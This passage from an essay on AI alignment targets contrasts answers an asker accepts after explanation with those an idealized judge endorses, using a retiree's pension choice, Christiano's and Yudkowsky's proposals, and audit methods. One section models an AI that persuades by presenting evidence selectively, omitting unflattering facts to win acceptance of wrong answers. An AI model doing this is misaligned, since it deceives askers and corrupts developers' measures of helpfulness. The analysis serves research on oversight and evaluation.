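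The theorem doesn't guarantee that there is only one fixed point. If the person always copies *J*'s reply, every value of *p* works, and a *J* that always recommends the lump sum satisfies the definition as well as one that never does. A little independent thought is enough to prevent this. Suppose the person copies *J* nine times out of ten, and otherwise works out the answer alone and chooses the annuity 80% of the time. The probability that *J* recommends the annuity must then satisfy

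p = 0.9p + 0.1 × 0.8,

and the only solution is *p* = 0.8.

Christiano worries that the person may be too limited for the process to help. A four-year-old with access to their own considered judgment about political economy would probably do no better than their first reaction, because they wouldn't know what to ask. An adult with a few days might look just as limited to something much smarter. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that adults have crossed a threshold that the child hasn't, since they know to ask how to approach a question and have time to use the reply. This is fairly clear for chess, where the argument from finished games guarantees the result, but nothing similar guarantees it for political economy or ethics. If there is no threshold, Christiano falls back on the claim that a person's considered judgment is probably still much wiser than the person.

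Christiano also worries that some text V could cause anyone who reads it to answer their own question with V. If *J* always replied V, the person would read V and answer V, so *J* = *R*(*J*) would hold and the considered judgment about everything would be V. He considers this extreme case unlikely, partly because the person can answer some questions without consulting *J*. A persuasive mistake that spreads from one answer to the next is more plausible, especially if the person searches through huge numbers of possible answers and picks whichever looks best.

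His remedy is for the person to check everything in great detail. Before reading an answer, they can ask *J* whether looking at it would lead them into a mistake. They can also repeat a comparison in several ways to make sure the results agree. He compares the problem to computing on unreliable hardware, where error correction works only if it removes more errors than it introduces.

A simple model shows how good the checking has to be. Suppose the person reads ten of *J*'s answers, and any corrupted answer that gets past their checks corrupts their own. If a share *v* of *J*'s answers are corrupted and the checks catch a share *c* of those, the share of the person's answers that end up corrupted is

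v′ = 1 − (1 − (1 − c)v)¹⁰.

For small *v*, this is about 10(1 − *c*)*v*. If the checks catch 80% of corrupted answers, 1% corruption becomes about 2% after one round and keeps growing until it reaches about 84%. If they catch 95%, corruption roughly halves each round. The threshold between growth and decline is 90%, and it rises if the person reads more answers. This calculation favors Christiano's proposal because it assumes that the checks stay reliable even though *J* helps with them.

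Considered judgment has an advantage over a single enormous deliberation because a real person can carry out any one step of it. Christiano uses this to approximate *J* with a machine that predicts the next entry in a log of questions and answers. Usually the machine only predicts what the person would say. About 1% of the time, the person also spends a few days on a training question, using the machine's predictions as *J*, and adds the answer to the log. If the predictions were perfect, they would satisfy *J* = *R*(*J*).

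Christiano has the machine generate training questions like the ones that people actually put to *J* in their work. If it picked them at random from all possible files, nearly all would be gibberish, and a predictor could get 99.999% of them right while failing on every question that makes sense.

### An adviser to the actual asker

Suppose the retiree asks, "What should I read next?" Someone who already knows everything about pensions doesn't need to read anything, so her choice of reading wouldn't help the retiree. Tubert (2016) discusses this problem as the conditional fallacy in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*. People have some reasons only because they are uninformed or not fully rational, and idealizing them removes those reasons.

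The standard reply is to make the judge an adviser to the actual asker. Tubert explains this with Michael Smith's example of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. A fully rational version of the player would walk over and shake her opponent's hand. The actual player is so angry that she would hit her opponent in the face with her racquet if she went near her. As an adviser, the rational version would tell the actual player to leave the court and calm down.

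The same change could reverse the pension recommendation. The idealized retiree, who has perfect investment skill, might take the lump sum for herself. But if she is advising a woman who has never bought a share and hates thinking about money, she might recommend the annuity and a short guide to what it would pay her husband.

An adviser also needs to know which of the asker's wishes to take as given. Tubert would hold fixed the desires that don't depend on other desires, and let the adviser criticize the rest. If someone wants to drink from a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin, the adviser should keep his desire for gin and drop his desire for what is in the glass. Likewise, the adviser would keep the retiree's wish to leave something to her children, but would drop her wish for the lump sum if she wanted it only because she wrongly thought she would owe no tax on it.

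Shemmer argues that this still doesn't explain how the adviser, who is an informed version of the actual person, should turn her own desires into advice for someone else. She might want leisure for herself and hard work for the actual person, but that wouldn't make hard work good for the actual person. Or she might undergo a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require, and want the actual person to convert too. Stipulating that the adviser is benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting someone's well-being, and well-being is what the theory is supposed to define.

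Developers have less reason to worry about the circularity, since they can ask for benevolent advice without offering a theory of well-being, but they still rely on some prior idea of what benevolence involves. Shemmer requires that someone the actual person has good reason to trust could, at least in principle, see the justification for the advice. This restores part of the demand for an explanation, although the person who understands it need not be the asker.

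### Experiences that don't fit in one life

Full information may be impossible even for an imaginary person. In an earlier article, Sobel argued that no one could know what all of her possible first kisses would be like, because after the first few she could no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never kissed anyone. Connie Rosati made a related argument in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). In a review of that paper, Norlin (1995) explains that someone can compare the tastes of licorice and peach ice cream while remaining the same person, but a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness require different sensibilities. A judge who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no settled character from which to prefer either.

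Norlin replies that Rosati shows such a judge is hard to imagine, but not impossible. Rosati's arguments also apply only to judges who know everything about their options. If "full information" means everything that the actual person is capable of knowing, the difficulty largely disappears. Christiano's person with a few days and access to *J* isn't assumed to have lived every life either. For the pension decision, a judge could learn a good deal from widowers with and without a survivor's pension, and wouldn't need to have lived both lives.

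Rosati also questions the judge's authority. Fully understanding an option may take emotional capacities that the asker lacks, so the judge may care about things the asker doesn't care about. Norlin compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants it. Norlin says it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their idealized selves wanted for them.

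### The order in which the judge hears the arguments

Even when an idealized judge has only a modest amount to learn, her verdict may depend on the order in which she learns it. Suppose the idealized retiree reads a hundred documents about pensions. If she starts with accounts of widows who ran out of money, she may decide that security is the main issue and read the rest as advice on how to get it. If she starts with accounts of inflation eroding fixed payments, she may read the rest looking for flaws in the case for annuities. She finishes with the same information either way, but if her verdicts differ, "what she would conclude after reading everything" has no single answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which extends this kind of idealization to humanity as a whole, faces the same difficulty.

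The order matters less for factual questions. Whichever document she reads first, she can correct a wrong first idea by calculating how long $300,000 will last at 2%. She has no such check when she weighs her own security against a bequest.

Letting the retiree choose the order herself doesn't solve the problem, because she has probably never thought about how an ideal version of her should deliberate. Letting her idealized self choose assumes that someone has already decided how to idealize her. The idealized self's later approval of the process isn't enough either, since Alice also came to approve of her assistant.

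The best reply is that different reading orders may lead to the same verdict. Imagine a thousand versions of the retiree, each reading the documents in a random order. If 970 of them endorse the annuity, the order hardly matters. If only 540 do, the idealized-judge standard doesn't favor either option, and a good answer would tell her that the choice is close and what it depends on. Someone still has to decide how much agreement is enough to count as endorsement.

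But versions of her that disagree about the best option can still nearly all agree on which options are bad. Practically every version might reject putting the whole $300,000 into her brother's restaurant. Order effects are therefore less of a problem for the idealized-judge standard when developers use it to rule out bad answers than when they use it to pick the best one.

### Why idealize at all?

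In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch questioned the reason for improving the judge. Sobel recounts his argument using a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong, and there would be no reason to fix it.

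Anyone who defends an idealized judge therefore has to say whether there is an independent truth about what the retiree should do. If there is, that truth is the standard, and the judge is just a good way to find it. If the judge's verdict is instead what makes an answer good, it is unclear why the judge needs better information. Enoch suspects that philosophers idealize because people's actual desires give implausible results, and that they adjust the judge until the results look right.

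Sobel replies that the extra information makes the judge's desire a response to the option as it really is. Someone who wants the lump sum because she imagines it will make her rich wants something she isn't being offered. An experimenter who wants to find out which ice cream a person likes best has her cleanse her palate between flavors and varies the order in which she tries them. The experimenter has no favorite in mind for her to discover, but the precautions still make sense because they help her respond to how each flavor actually tastes to her. Sobel adds that a philosopher who wanted to rig the results would be unlikely to choose a judge whose preferences are so hard to know.

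Enoch makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Developers could do the same by adopting the idealized judge as a training target without claiming that it captures what people ordinarily mean by a good answer.

Enoch's argument doesn't undermine using the judge for the retiree's factual questions, because their answers don't depend on the judge, just as the time doesn't depend on a watch. For questions about her priorities, Sobel's reply justifies ensuring that the judge knows what life on each pension would be like. It doesn't obviously justify letting the judge grow much smarter or simulate a civilization before answering, as Christiano's imaginary user may. Those changes might help the judge see the two options more accurately, but they might also give her new priorities. A developer who defends the changes by saying they lead to better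 advice needs a way to recognize better advice without relying on the judge.

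## Where the two standards agree and where they part

Sometimes the judge knows only one fact that the asker doesn't, and that fact is easy to tell her. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision. Fred's volition is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

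We find Fred's volition by imagining what he would want if he knew more, which makes it an extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* compares this to bringing lemonade to a friend who asked for orange juice when the refrigerator has none. Arbital lists three ways to extrapolate: giving the person more facts, more arguments, or more self-knowledge. The retiree might need more self-knowledge. She may say she wants the lump sum for its flexibility when she is really angry with her employer and wants nothing more to do with the company, and more information about pensions wouldn't help her notice that.

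Yudkowsky lists several ways that someone who knows where the diamond is could help Fred, including advising him to ask for box B, letting him look inside both boxes, handing him box B, and quietly moving the diamond into box A. All of these can get Fred the diamond, but the last two don't require him to change his mind. A question-answering AI can only tell him "box B" and explain why. If he believes the answer, he accepts what a judge who knew the boxes' contents would endorse, so the answer is good by both standards.

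### Short, medium and long distance

Yudkowsky describes three levels of "distance", a measure of how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to their present self and how firm the steps of the extrapolation were.

| Distance | How the present person would react | Pension example |
|---|---|---|
| Short | She would readily agree once someone explained it | Choose an annuity that continues to pay your husband, because the basic one stops when you die |
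| Medium | She would need extended education and argument, after which it would seem obvious | Take the annuity as insurance against living to 97 |
| Long | She would find it incomprehensible | Take the annuity because of a theory about duties to one's older self that nobody has yet thought of |

Long distance is different from strong disagreement. A retiree who is outraged by a recommendation understands at least some of it, whereas a verdict at long distance would mean nothing to her.

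Yudkowsky illustrates a great distance by making Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asking what he would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred would need years of teaching before he could write any. Different possible Freds would probably write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognize any of those Freds as himself. Yet today's Fred would object to an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is. The details of an idealized verdict can therefore be far from anything a person now thinks, even if he would already reject some of what it rules out.

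Yudkowsky would also give distant verdicts more weight as warnings than as instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He doesn't think this justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. For the retiree, an incomprehensible verdict could be a good reason to put off an irreversible choice but would be a poor reason to make one.

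The two standards agree at short distance almost by definition, because a short-distance verdict is one the asker would accept after an explanation. But this only covers answers the judge endorses. Distance measures how easily the asker would accept the right answer, not whether they would reject a wrong one. Fred would readily believe "box B" from someone who opened the boxes, but he might just as readily believe "box A" from someone who claimed to have seen the diamond there.

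When there is a moderate gap in understanding between the asker and the idealized judge, the two standards agree only if the asker gets enough time. A retiree may reject advice to buy an annuity after a two-minute explanation and accept it after a weekend course, while the judge's verdict stays the same. When the gap is large, the asker would not come to accept the answer through understanding it under any realistic conditions.

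Even a simple fact can be hard to convey. Yudkowsky imagines a man named Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but who would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this self-contradiction "muddle." He uses "spread" for cases where there is no single verdict to measure the distance to, as when 540 of a thousand idealized retirees choose the annuity and 460 don't.

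### Four combinations

The asker can accept or reject an answer, and the judge can endorse or reject it. The pension case can produce all four combinations.

| Asker, after the explanation | Idealized judge | The answer | Acceptance after explanation | Idealized-judge standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Endorses | "Choose the annuity that continues to pay your husband." | Give this answer | Give this answer |
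| Accepts | Rejects | "Take the lump sum. At 7% a year it earns $1,750 a month, so you can draw $1,600 forever." | Give this answer | Recommend the annuity |
| Rejects | Endorses | "Take the annuity as insurance against a long life." | Find an answer she would accept | Give this answer |
| Rejects | Rejects | "Put all $300,000 into your brother's restaurant." | Don't give this answer | Don't give this answer |

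The argument that persuades her to take the lump sum has correct arithmetic, but its weakness is that it assumes the fund earns 7% every year. If the fund instead loses 30% in the first year and earns 7% a year after that, the money runs out when she is about 83. The judge knows this and she doesn't, so the answer passes only the standard based on her acceptance. A good rebuttal would mention the bad first year, and she might then reject the answer too. Requiring a rebuttal can therefore bring the two standards closer.

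The retiree has heard the argument about living to 97, but she still thinks the annuity is a bad bet because she might die at 70 and leave nothing. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should normally stop when a friend refuses, but the refusal doesn't settle what the AI should answer instead. Acceptance after explanation favors the lump sum only if she would accept it, and she may reject both.

The AI could instead give an answer that makes no recommendation: "If the lump sum earns 4% a year, it will last until you are 89. Only the annuity is certain to pay you after that. How much would it worry you to run out?" She could accept this, and the judge could endorse every sentence of it. But the judge may still consider it worse than a recommendation, because it leaves her to do the weighing she asked for help with. An AI can often get the two standards to agree by saying less, but its answer may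 then help the asker less.

When the asker and the idealized judge both reject an answer, the AI learns what not to recommend but not what to say instead. Their reasons may also differ. The retiree may dislike her brother's cooking, while the judge objects to putting all her savings into one business. If the brother hired a better chef, she might change her mind, but the judge would still object.

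### A proof that a computer checked

An asker can also have excellent reason to believe an answer whose explanation she can't follow. In October 2026, OpenAI used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once when each involves up to three true-or-false variables. With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm can do fundamentally better: for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps.

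Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a much smaller factor, it is

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The ratio of this exponent to *n* shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any positive constant *c*. But the ratio shrinks very slowly. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Nobody can run the algorithm on an input large enough for it to beat exhaustive search, so anyone who accepts the result has to rely on the proof.

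OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the previous ones. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that he hadn't verified the proof himself, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that another OpenAI proof, on a problem he had worked on, was correct. He cited the reported Lean version, but said he would need time to digest the proof. Reece (2026), in *AI-assisted science*, didn't claim to understand OpenAI's results after an hour of reading about them, but was still convinced that AI was making progress in science.

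Suppose someone asks an AI whether the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, and it answers "no" and explains that the proof checker Lean has accepted a proof. This tells her why she should believe the answer, but not why the hypothesis is false. It should still count as an explanation for her yes-or-no question if she knows what Lean establishes. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. Szeider checked the statement and found that it expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

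The Lean proof also separates the two parts of Yudkowsky's definition of distance. Its steps are about as firm as steps can be, but explaining it to most people would take a long time. The asker can still agree with the judge, because the checker is very unlikely to accept a false statement.

However, if she knows only that Lean accepted the proof, she may draw the wrong conclusions. She might expect the new algorithm to speed up the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Fortnow points out that it doesn't, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables. She might also conclude that the many results that assumed the hypothesis are now worthless. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them survive with a very small change if researchers instead assume a weaker hypothesis from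 1990, which rules out algorithms for 3-SAT whose exponent is *n* raised to a power below 1, such as *n*⁰·⁹⁹. For large enough *n*, the exponent of OpenAI's algorithm is bigger than any such power, so the older hypothesis could still be true. An exam of the kind Armstrong proposed could cover both points, and the checker's verdict alone wouldn't help her pass.

People who check proofs by hand face the same problem. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours in 1985 checking every step of a proof for his adviser, Michael Sipser. When he began to present it, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it, and Fortnow "had nothing." He did not really understand the result until years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof. He never fully understood the original proofs of some other famous theorems, and trusted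 their authors and other readers instead.

Later work can narrow the gap between the two standards in the same way, by finding an easier explanation of the same answer. OpenAI, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says it has asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that traded the best bound for simplicity. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. They had used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem. By then, Siggy (2026), in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, was outlining the argument on a general-interest blog.

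The same thing happened with OpenAI's proof of a new limit on how many steps it takes to multiply large matrices. ECCC's *All reports in year 2026* (2026), a list of papers on computational complexity, includes two expositions of it. Amir Shpilka made the proof elementary and had it give explicit algorithms. Baitian Li identified a single new technique as central to the proof.

An answer's distance therefore depends on who is asking and on what explanations people have found so far. A good chart might help the retiree as O'Donnell helped complexity theorists, by making insurance against a long life clear in ten minutes instead of a weekend. But no proof checker can confirm that she should care more about her husband's income than about her children's inheritance. If an idealized judge reached that conclusion after centuries of thought, the retiree would have no explanation she could follow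 and no mechanical check to trust instead.

### Selective evidence and a rational asker

The retiree who believed the 7% calculation arguably reasoned badly, but the two standards can disagree even when the asker reasons perfectly. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in 2011 with the example of a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate in order to persuade a judge to convict. Their numbers apply equally well to an AI explaining its answers.

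Suppose 100 retirees each ask an AI whether the fund their bank recommends for their lump sum is good value. The AI says "yes" to all of them, which is correct for 30. It then presents a case for its answer to all 30 of those retirees and to 30 of the other 70, and stays silent with the rest.

| | AI presents a case | AI stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" is correct | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| "Yes" is wrong | 30 | 40 | 70 |
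| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Each retiree accepts an answer if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be correct. Before hearing anything, she puts the chance at 30%. If she hears a case, Bayes' rule raises it to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5,

so she accepts. If the AI stays silent, she knows that "yes" is wrong and rejects it. In total, 60 of the 100 accept, and half of those are wrong. A judge who saw all the evidence would endorse only the 30 correct answers.

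This calculation makes several assumptions:

- The AI knows which answers are correct, and can find an equally convincing case for a wrong one.
- It commits to its rule before it learns which answers are correct, and the retirees know the rule.
- The retirees have no other evidence and start from the correct figure of 30%.
- They accept when the probability is exactly 50%. If they needed slightly more, the AI would present slightly fewer cases for wrong answers.

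None of this requires the AI to say anything false, since it can simply leave out the unflattering facts about the fund.

The AI can argue for at most three in seven of the wrong answers. If it argued for more, askers who heard a case would put the chance that the answer was right below 50%, and nobody would accept. The largest share of answers that such an AI can get people to accept is the starting probability divided by the threshold, here 0.3/0.5. A stricter asker therefore comes closer to the judge. Askers who insisted on 90% would accept about 33% of the answers, and only a tenth of those would be wrong.

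At the 50% threshold, the explanations don't make the retirees any more accurate. Without explanations, everyone would reject "yes", including the 30 for whom it was correct. With them, nobody rejects a correct answer, but 30 accept a wrong one. Acceptances rise from 0 to 60, so a developer who counted them would think the AI had become much more helpful.

A rebuttal may not reduce the number of wrong answers accepted, because the AI can respond by arguing for more of them. Suppose an opponent exposes half of the arguments for wrong answers and never undermines an argument for a right one. If the AI kept to its old rule, 15 wrong answers would survive instead of 30. But the AI can argue for 60 of the 70 wrong answers instead of 30. Half of those survive, so 30 wrong answers are still accepted, and the total number of retirees who accept stays at 60. The opponent reduces the number of accepted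 errors only if it exposes more than four-sevenths of the arguments for wrong answers, or about 57%. At 80%, even an AI that argued for every wrong answer would get only 14 of them accepted.

The results are much worse if the retirees are mistaken about the AI's rule. Suppose they think it argues for only one wrong answer in seven. Hearing a case then raises their estimate that "yes" is right to 75%, so the AI can argue for every answer and all 100 will accept, including the 70 for whom "yes" is wrong. Later experiments test how people respond to persuasive cases for wrong answers.

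### When it makes sense to defer

If the asker can't follow the judge's reasons, she needs some other ground for adopting the judge's verdict. Abram Demski offers one in *Legitimate Deliberation*, an essay on what could make people trust an AI. Demski says that Alice endorses Bob's beliefs if she expects that, on learning them, she would adopt them. For a statement *X*, we can write this as

P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = p) = p.

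Alice endorses Bob's view of *X* if, supposing that he gives *X* a probability of *p*, she gives it *p* too. She can endorse him on everything or only on some subjects. She endorses him on a decision if she would copy his best guess about which option is best. The retiree might endorse an actuary's view of how long the money will last, but not the actuary's choice of pension.

Endorsement also constrains what Alice believes now. If we average the equation over everything Bob might say, her present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects from him. Suppose the retiree thinks there is a 40% chance that the lump sum will last until she is 89, and thinks the judge is equally likely to say 70% or 10%. The average is 40%, so her beliefs are consistent. If she then learns that the judge says 70%, she moves to 70%. But if she had been sure all along that the judge would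 say 70%, she should already have believed it, because she can't consistently endorse the judge and knowingly hold a different view on the same question.

This can resolve cases where the judge endorses an answer that the asker rejects. If the asker endorses the judge on that question and learns the verdict, she has reason to accept it even if she still doesn't understand the explanation, much as Fortnow accepted a proof he hadn't checked. Without that endorsement she has no such reason, however much the judge knows. Someone who hates chocolate wouldn't expect to adopt the chocolate-obsessed adviser's choice of pie, even if that adviser knows everything about pies.

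Demski cautions that the equation describes how Alice now expects to respond to Bob's beliefs, and that outside classical Bayesian theory her actual response may surprise her. The retiree might expect to defer to a judge who recommended the annuity, then find she can't accept the recommendation when she hears it. That wouldn't necessarily be irrational, since she may not have imagined the situation vividly enough.

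A later or better-informed self doesn't always deserve endorsement either. Demski wouldn't defer to his memory a year from now about what he had for lunch yesterday, or to himself while drunk, dreaming or exhausted. He also warns against building an AI that searches for whatever people would endorse most strongly, because it would probably exploit a flaw in how they decide whom to trust. He therefore distinguishes endorsement from legitimacy, his word for the good reasoning that people try to endorse but can misjudge.

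The retiree has a further difficulty: she can't hear from the idealized judge, only from someone reporting what the judge would say. Endorsing the judge doesn't commit her to endorsing the reporter. If the AI had told her "an ideal judge would say yes" about the fund instead of "yes", following the same rule about when to speak up, she should still have put the chance that it was right at 50%.

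## What can be measured under each standard

A developer can record whether the retiree accepts the annuity after an explanation, but nobody can record a reply from the idealized judge. This is the main practical argument for acceptance after explanation. But a developer who knows only that people accept an AI's answers doesn't know whether they would accept wrong ones just as readily.

### Recording acceptance

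For each answer, a developer can record what the asker believed beforehand, which explanation she received, how long she spent on it, whether she accepted the answer, and how she did on an exam like Armstrong's. This takes fairly little time. If the explanation takes two minutes and the exam takes five, 1,000 askers together spend about 117 hours. An actuary who spent two hours on each of their questions would need 2,000 hours.

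Askers who leave early are one source of bias in the record. In the earlier example, 45 of 100 askers accepted and 40 left before the explanation. The developer could pay a random 20 of those 40 to come back and hear it. If 5 of them accept, the best estimate for the whole group is 45 + 40 × 0.25 = 55 acceptances in 100, well below the 75% among those who stayed. This estimate assumes that the payment doesn't make people more likely to accept.

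Hurried askers are harder to spot because they do give a reply. Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes a pilot study in which paid online workers judged whether political statements were true. Each worker gave a probability within 20 seconds, then could revise it within limits of 60, 180 and 540 seconds. Most used far less time than the limits allowed. At the first revision, 12% of judgments crossed the 50% mark, as did 11% at the second and 5% at the third. With more time, people became much more confident but only somewhat more accurate. On political statements, their squared error, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, tended to rise. A firm "yes" at the end of a long conversation may therefore be no better evidence than a hesitant one near the start.

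Even people who have thought carefully may answer differently depending on when they are asked. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of patients' wishes about care at the end of life, in which most patients' preferences were stable but about 30% changed unpredictably. A developer could ask a random half of retirees for their verdict immediately and the other half a week later. Comparing the two groups would show how much the acceptance rate depends on timing, but not which time to use.

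### The acceptance gap

A more informative measure than the acceptance rate is the acceptance gap, the share of correct answers that askers accept minus the share of incorrect answers that they accept:

gap = P(accept | correct) − P(accept | incorrect).

Suppose two AIs each answer 1,000 questions, and each gets 800 right and 200 wrong.

| | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Acceptance rate | Acceptance gap |
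|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 720 of 800 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 90% | 0 points |
| Second AI | 640 of 800 (80%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 68% | 60 points |

A developer who looks only at the acceptance rate will prefer the first AI. But its askers accept right and wrong answers equally often, so an accepted answer has an 80% chance of being correct, the same as any other answer from that AI. With the second AI, an accepted answer has a 94% chance of being correct.

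But a large gap doesn't guarantee that explanations help people decide. In the earlier example of selective evidence, askers accepted all 30 correct answers and 30 of the 70 incorrect ones. The gap was 57 points, yet they judged no more answers correctly than if they had rejected all 100. The developer also needs to know how common wrong answers are.

Measuring the gap requires many wrong answers, and a good AI gives few. If only 20 of its 1,000 answers are wrong and askers accept 18 of those, the true acceptance rate for its wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Experimenters can avoid this shortage with consultancy, in which an adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and a person decides whether to accept it. But an assigned mistake may be easier or harder to notice than one the AI would make by itself.

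The more serious limitation is that measuring the gap requires knowing which answers are correct. For the retiree, a developer can measure the gap for the question of whether $300,000 will last until she is 85 at a 2% return. Nobody has an answer key for whether she should take the annuity, so there the developer has only an acceptance rate. Acceptance is easiest to interpret on questions where a developer could have checked the answer directly.

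### A deliberation that nobody can run

Christiano imagines a user who may deliberate long enough to found new sciences. He admits on Arbital that the quality of the proposal depends on a process nobody can ever run. As a result, nobody can test whether the definition of the idealized judge is reasonable, and the AI can't have training data for the kind of problem it is meant to solve. It has to learn from questions people can answer and apply what it learns to questions they can't, and Christiano says this transfer may or may not happen.

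Christiano finds these problems troubling but not fatal. He expects that a failed system would probably just not work, and he thinks success is more likely than a harmful failure. That is less reassuring for advice than for a machine that acts on its own, because a failed robot stands still, while a pension recommendation that doesn't match the judge's verdict can still read like good advice. Christiano also sees the problems as a reason to look for methods that can train an AI on the same kind of question it will later face. For a question-answering AI, that means replacing the idealized judge with an observable proxy.

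### Auditing against long deliberations

In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano suggests using real deliberation sparingly. Whenever the machine needs a human judgment, it flips a coin that might come up heads 0.001% of the time. If the coin lands heads, the machine consults a person; otherwise, it predicts what the person would have said had it landed heads, and acts on that prediction. At that rate, a person reviews about one decision in 100,000 and can spend a long time on it. Christiano notes that a group could also make the judgment, with a whole democracy as an extreme example.

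The coin also makes the reviewed cases representative. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that if the machine can't predict which cases people will review, those cases can't differ noticeably from the rest. A machine that behaves well on the reviewed cases must therefore behave well on the others. This idea largely changed Christiano's mind. He had expected that human judgments could only give an advanced AI supporting information, and that some other method would have to define correct behavior.

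Suppose an AI answers questions from 10,000 retirees. A developer chooses 100 of them at random and pays each to spend two days on her question, with access to documents and a pension specialist. Ninety reach the conclusion the AI gave. A standard 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate among all 10,000 is roughly 83% to 94%, so between about 600 and 1,700 of them would have reached a different conclusion after two days of thought.

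The retirees have to reach their conclusions before they see the AI's answer, or the audit will partly measure how persuasive the AI is. The audit also takes 200 days of people's time, and halving the width of the interval would take about 800 days. Even then, it could easily miss rare disastrous answers. If 10 of the 10,000 answers are disastrous, an audit of 100 has about a 90% chance of including none of them.

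The 90% should also be compared with a baseline. Christiano suggests recording the circumstances of each decision and testing whether an AI or a human better predicts the result of a long deliberation. If the retirees' own first guesses matched their two-day conclusions 92% of the time, the AI's 90% would be unimpressive.

But the interval describes agreement with what a real person concludes after two days of thought, not with what an idealized judge would conclude. If, after two days, nearly all retirees still underestimate how long they will live, an AI that predicts their conclusions perfectly will repeat their mistake and score 100%. More audits would only measure agreement with that mistake more precisely. Christiano points out that the predictor never needs superhuman ability, since it only has to predict a human. This makes the method practical, but it limits the target to the quality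 of the deliberation people actually carry out.

### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to make such data easier to collect. If finding the errors in a lecture takes five hours, collecting millions of careful reviews is impractical, but people's impressions after 30 seconds are quick to gather. The researchers proposed collecting many fast judgments and a few slow ones, then training a model to predict the slow ones.

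More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments on two kinds of question. Some questions called for rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and people couldn't look anything up. Others asked whether a politician's statement was true, and people could do research online. Each person gave a fast, a medium and a slow probability. Even the slow judgments took at most about four minutes for the estimates and eight for the political statements, whereas Christiano had days in mind.

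The models had to predict what probability a particular person would give at the slow stage. The table shows their mean squared error, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Estimates | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best model, trained with all available slow judgments | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best model, trained with 97% of slow judgments removed | 0.112 | 0.127 |
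| Predict the correct answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |

Removing nearly all the slow judgments made the predictions only somewhat worse, but Evans and colleagues warned that their data had serious limitations. The slow judgments were too similar to the fast ones, so the task hardly tested whether a model could predict the effect of thinking longer. The researchers also couldn't reliably separate differences between people from noise. One of the best models used neither the identity of the person answering nor the text of the question. We therefore can't tell from the study whether a model could predict how a particular retiree would change her mind.

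The last row of the table shows how far from the truth people can be after deliberating. Predicting that people would always give the correct answer with full confidence did worse than always predicting 50%. People were often unsure or wrong even at the slow stage, so a good predictor of their judgments has to reproduce their uncertainty and mistakes. An idealized judge wouldn't make those mistakes.

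Evans explains that the project aimed to predict slow judgments instead of truth because many important judgments depend on preferences and aren't objectively true or false. The task closest to the retiree's question involved a judgment of this kind. The team asked researchers how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work, but didn't get enough data.

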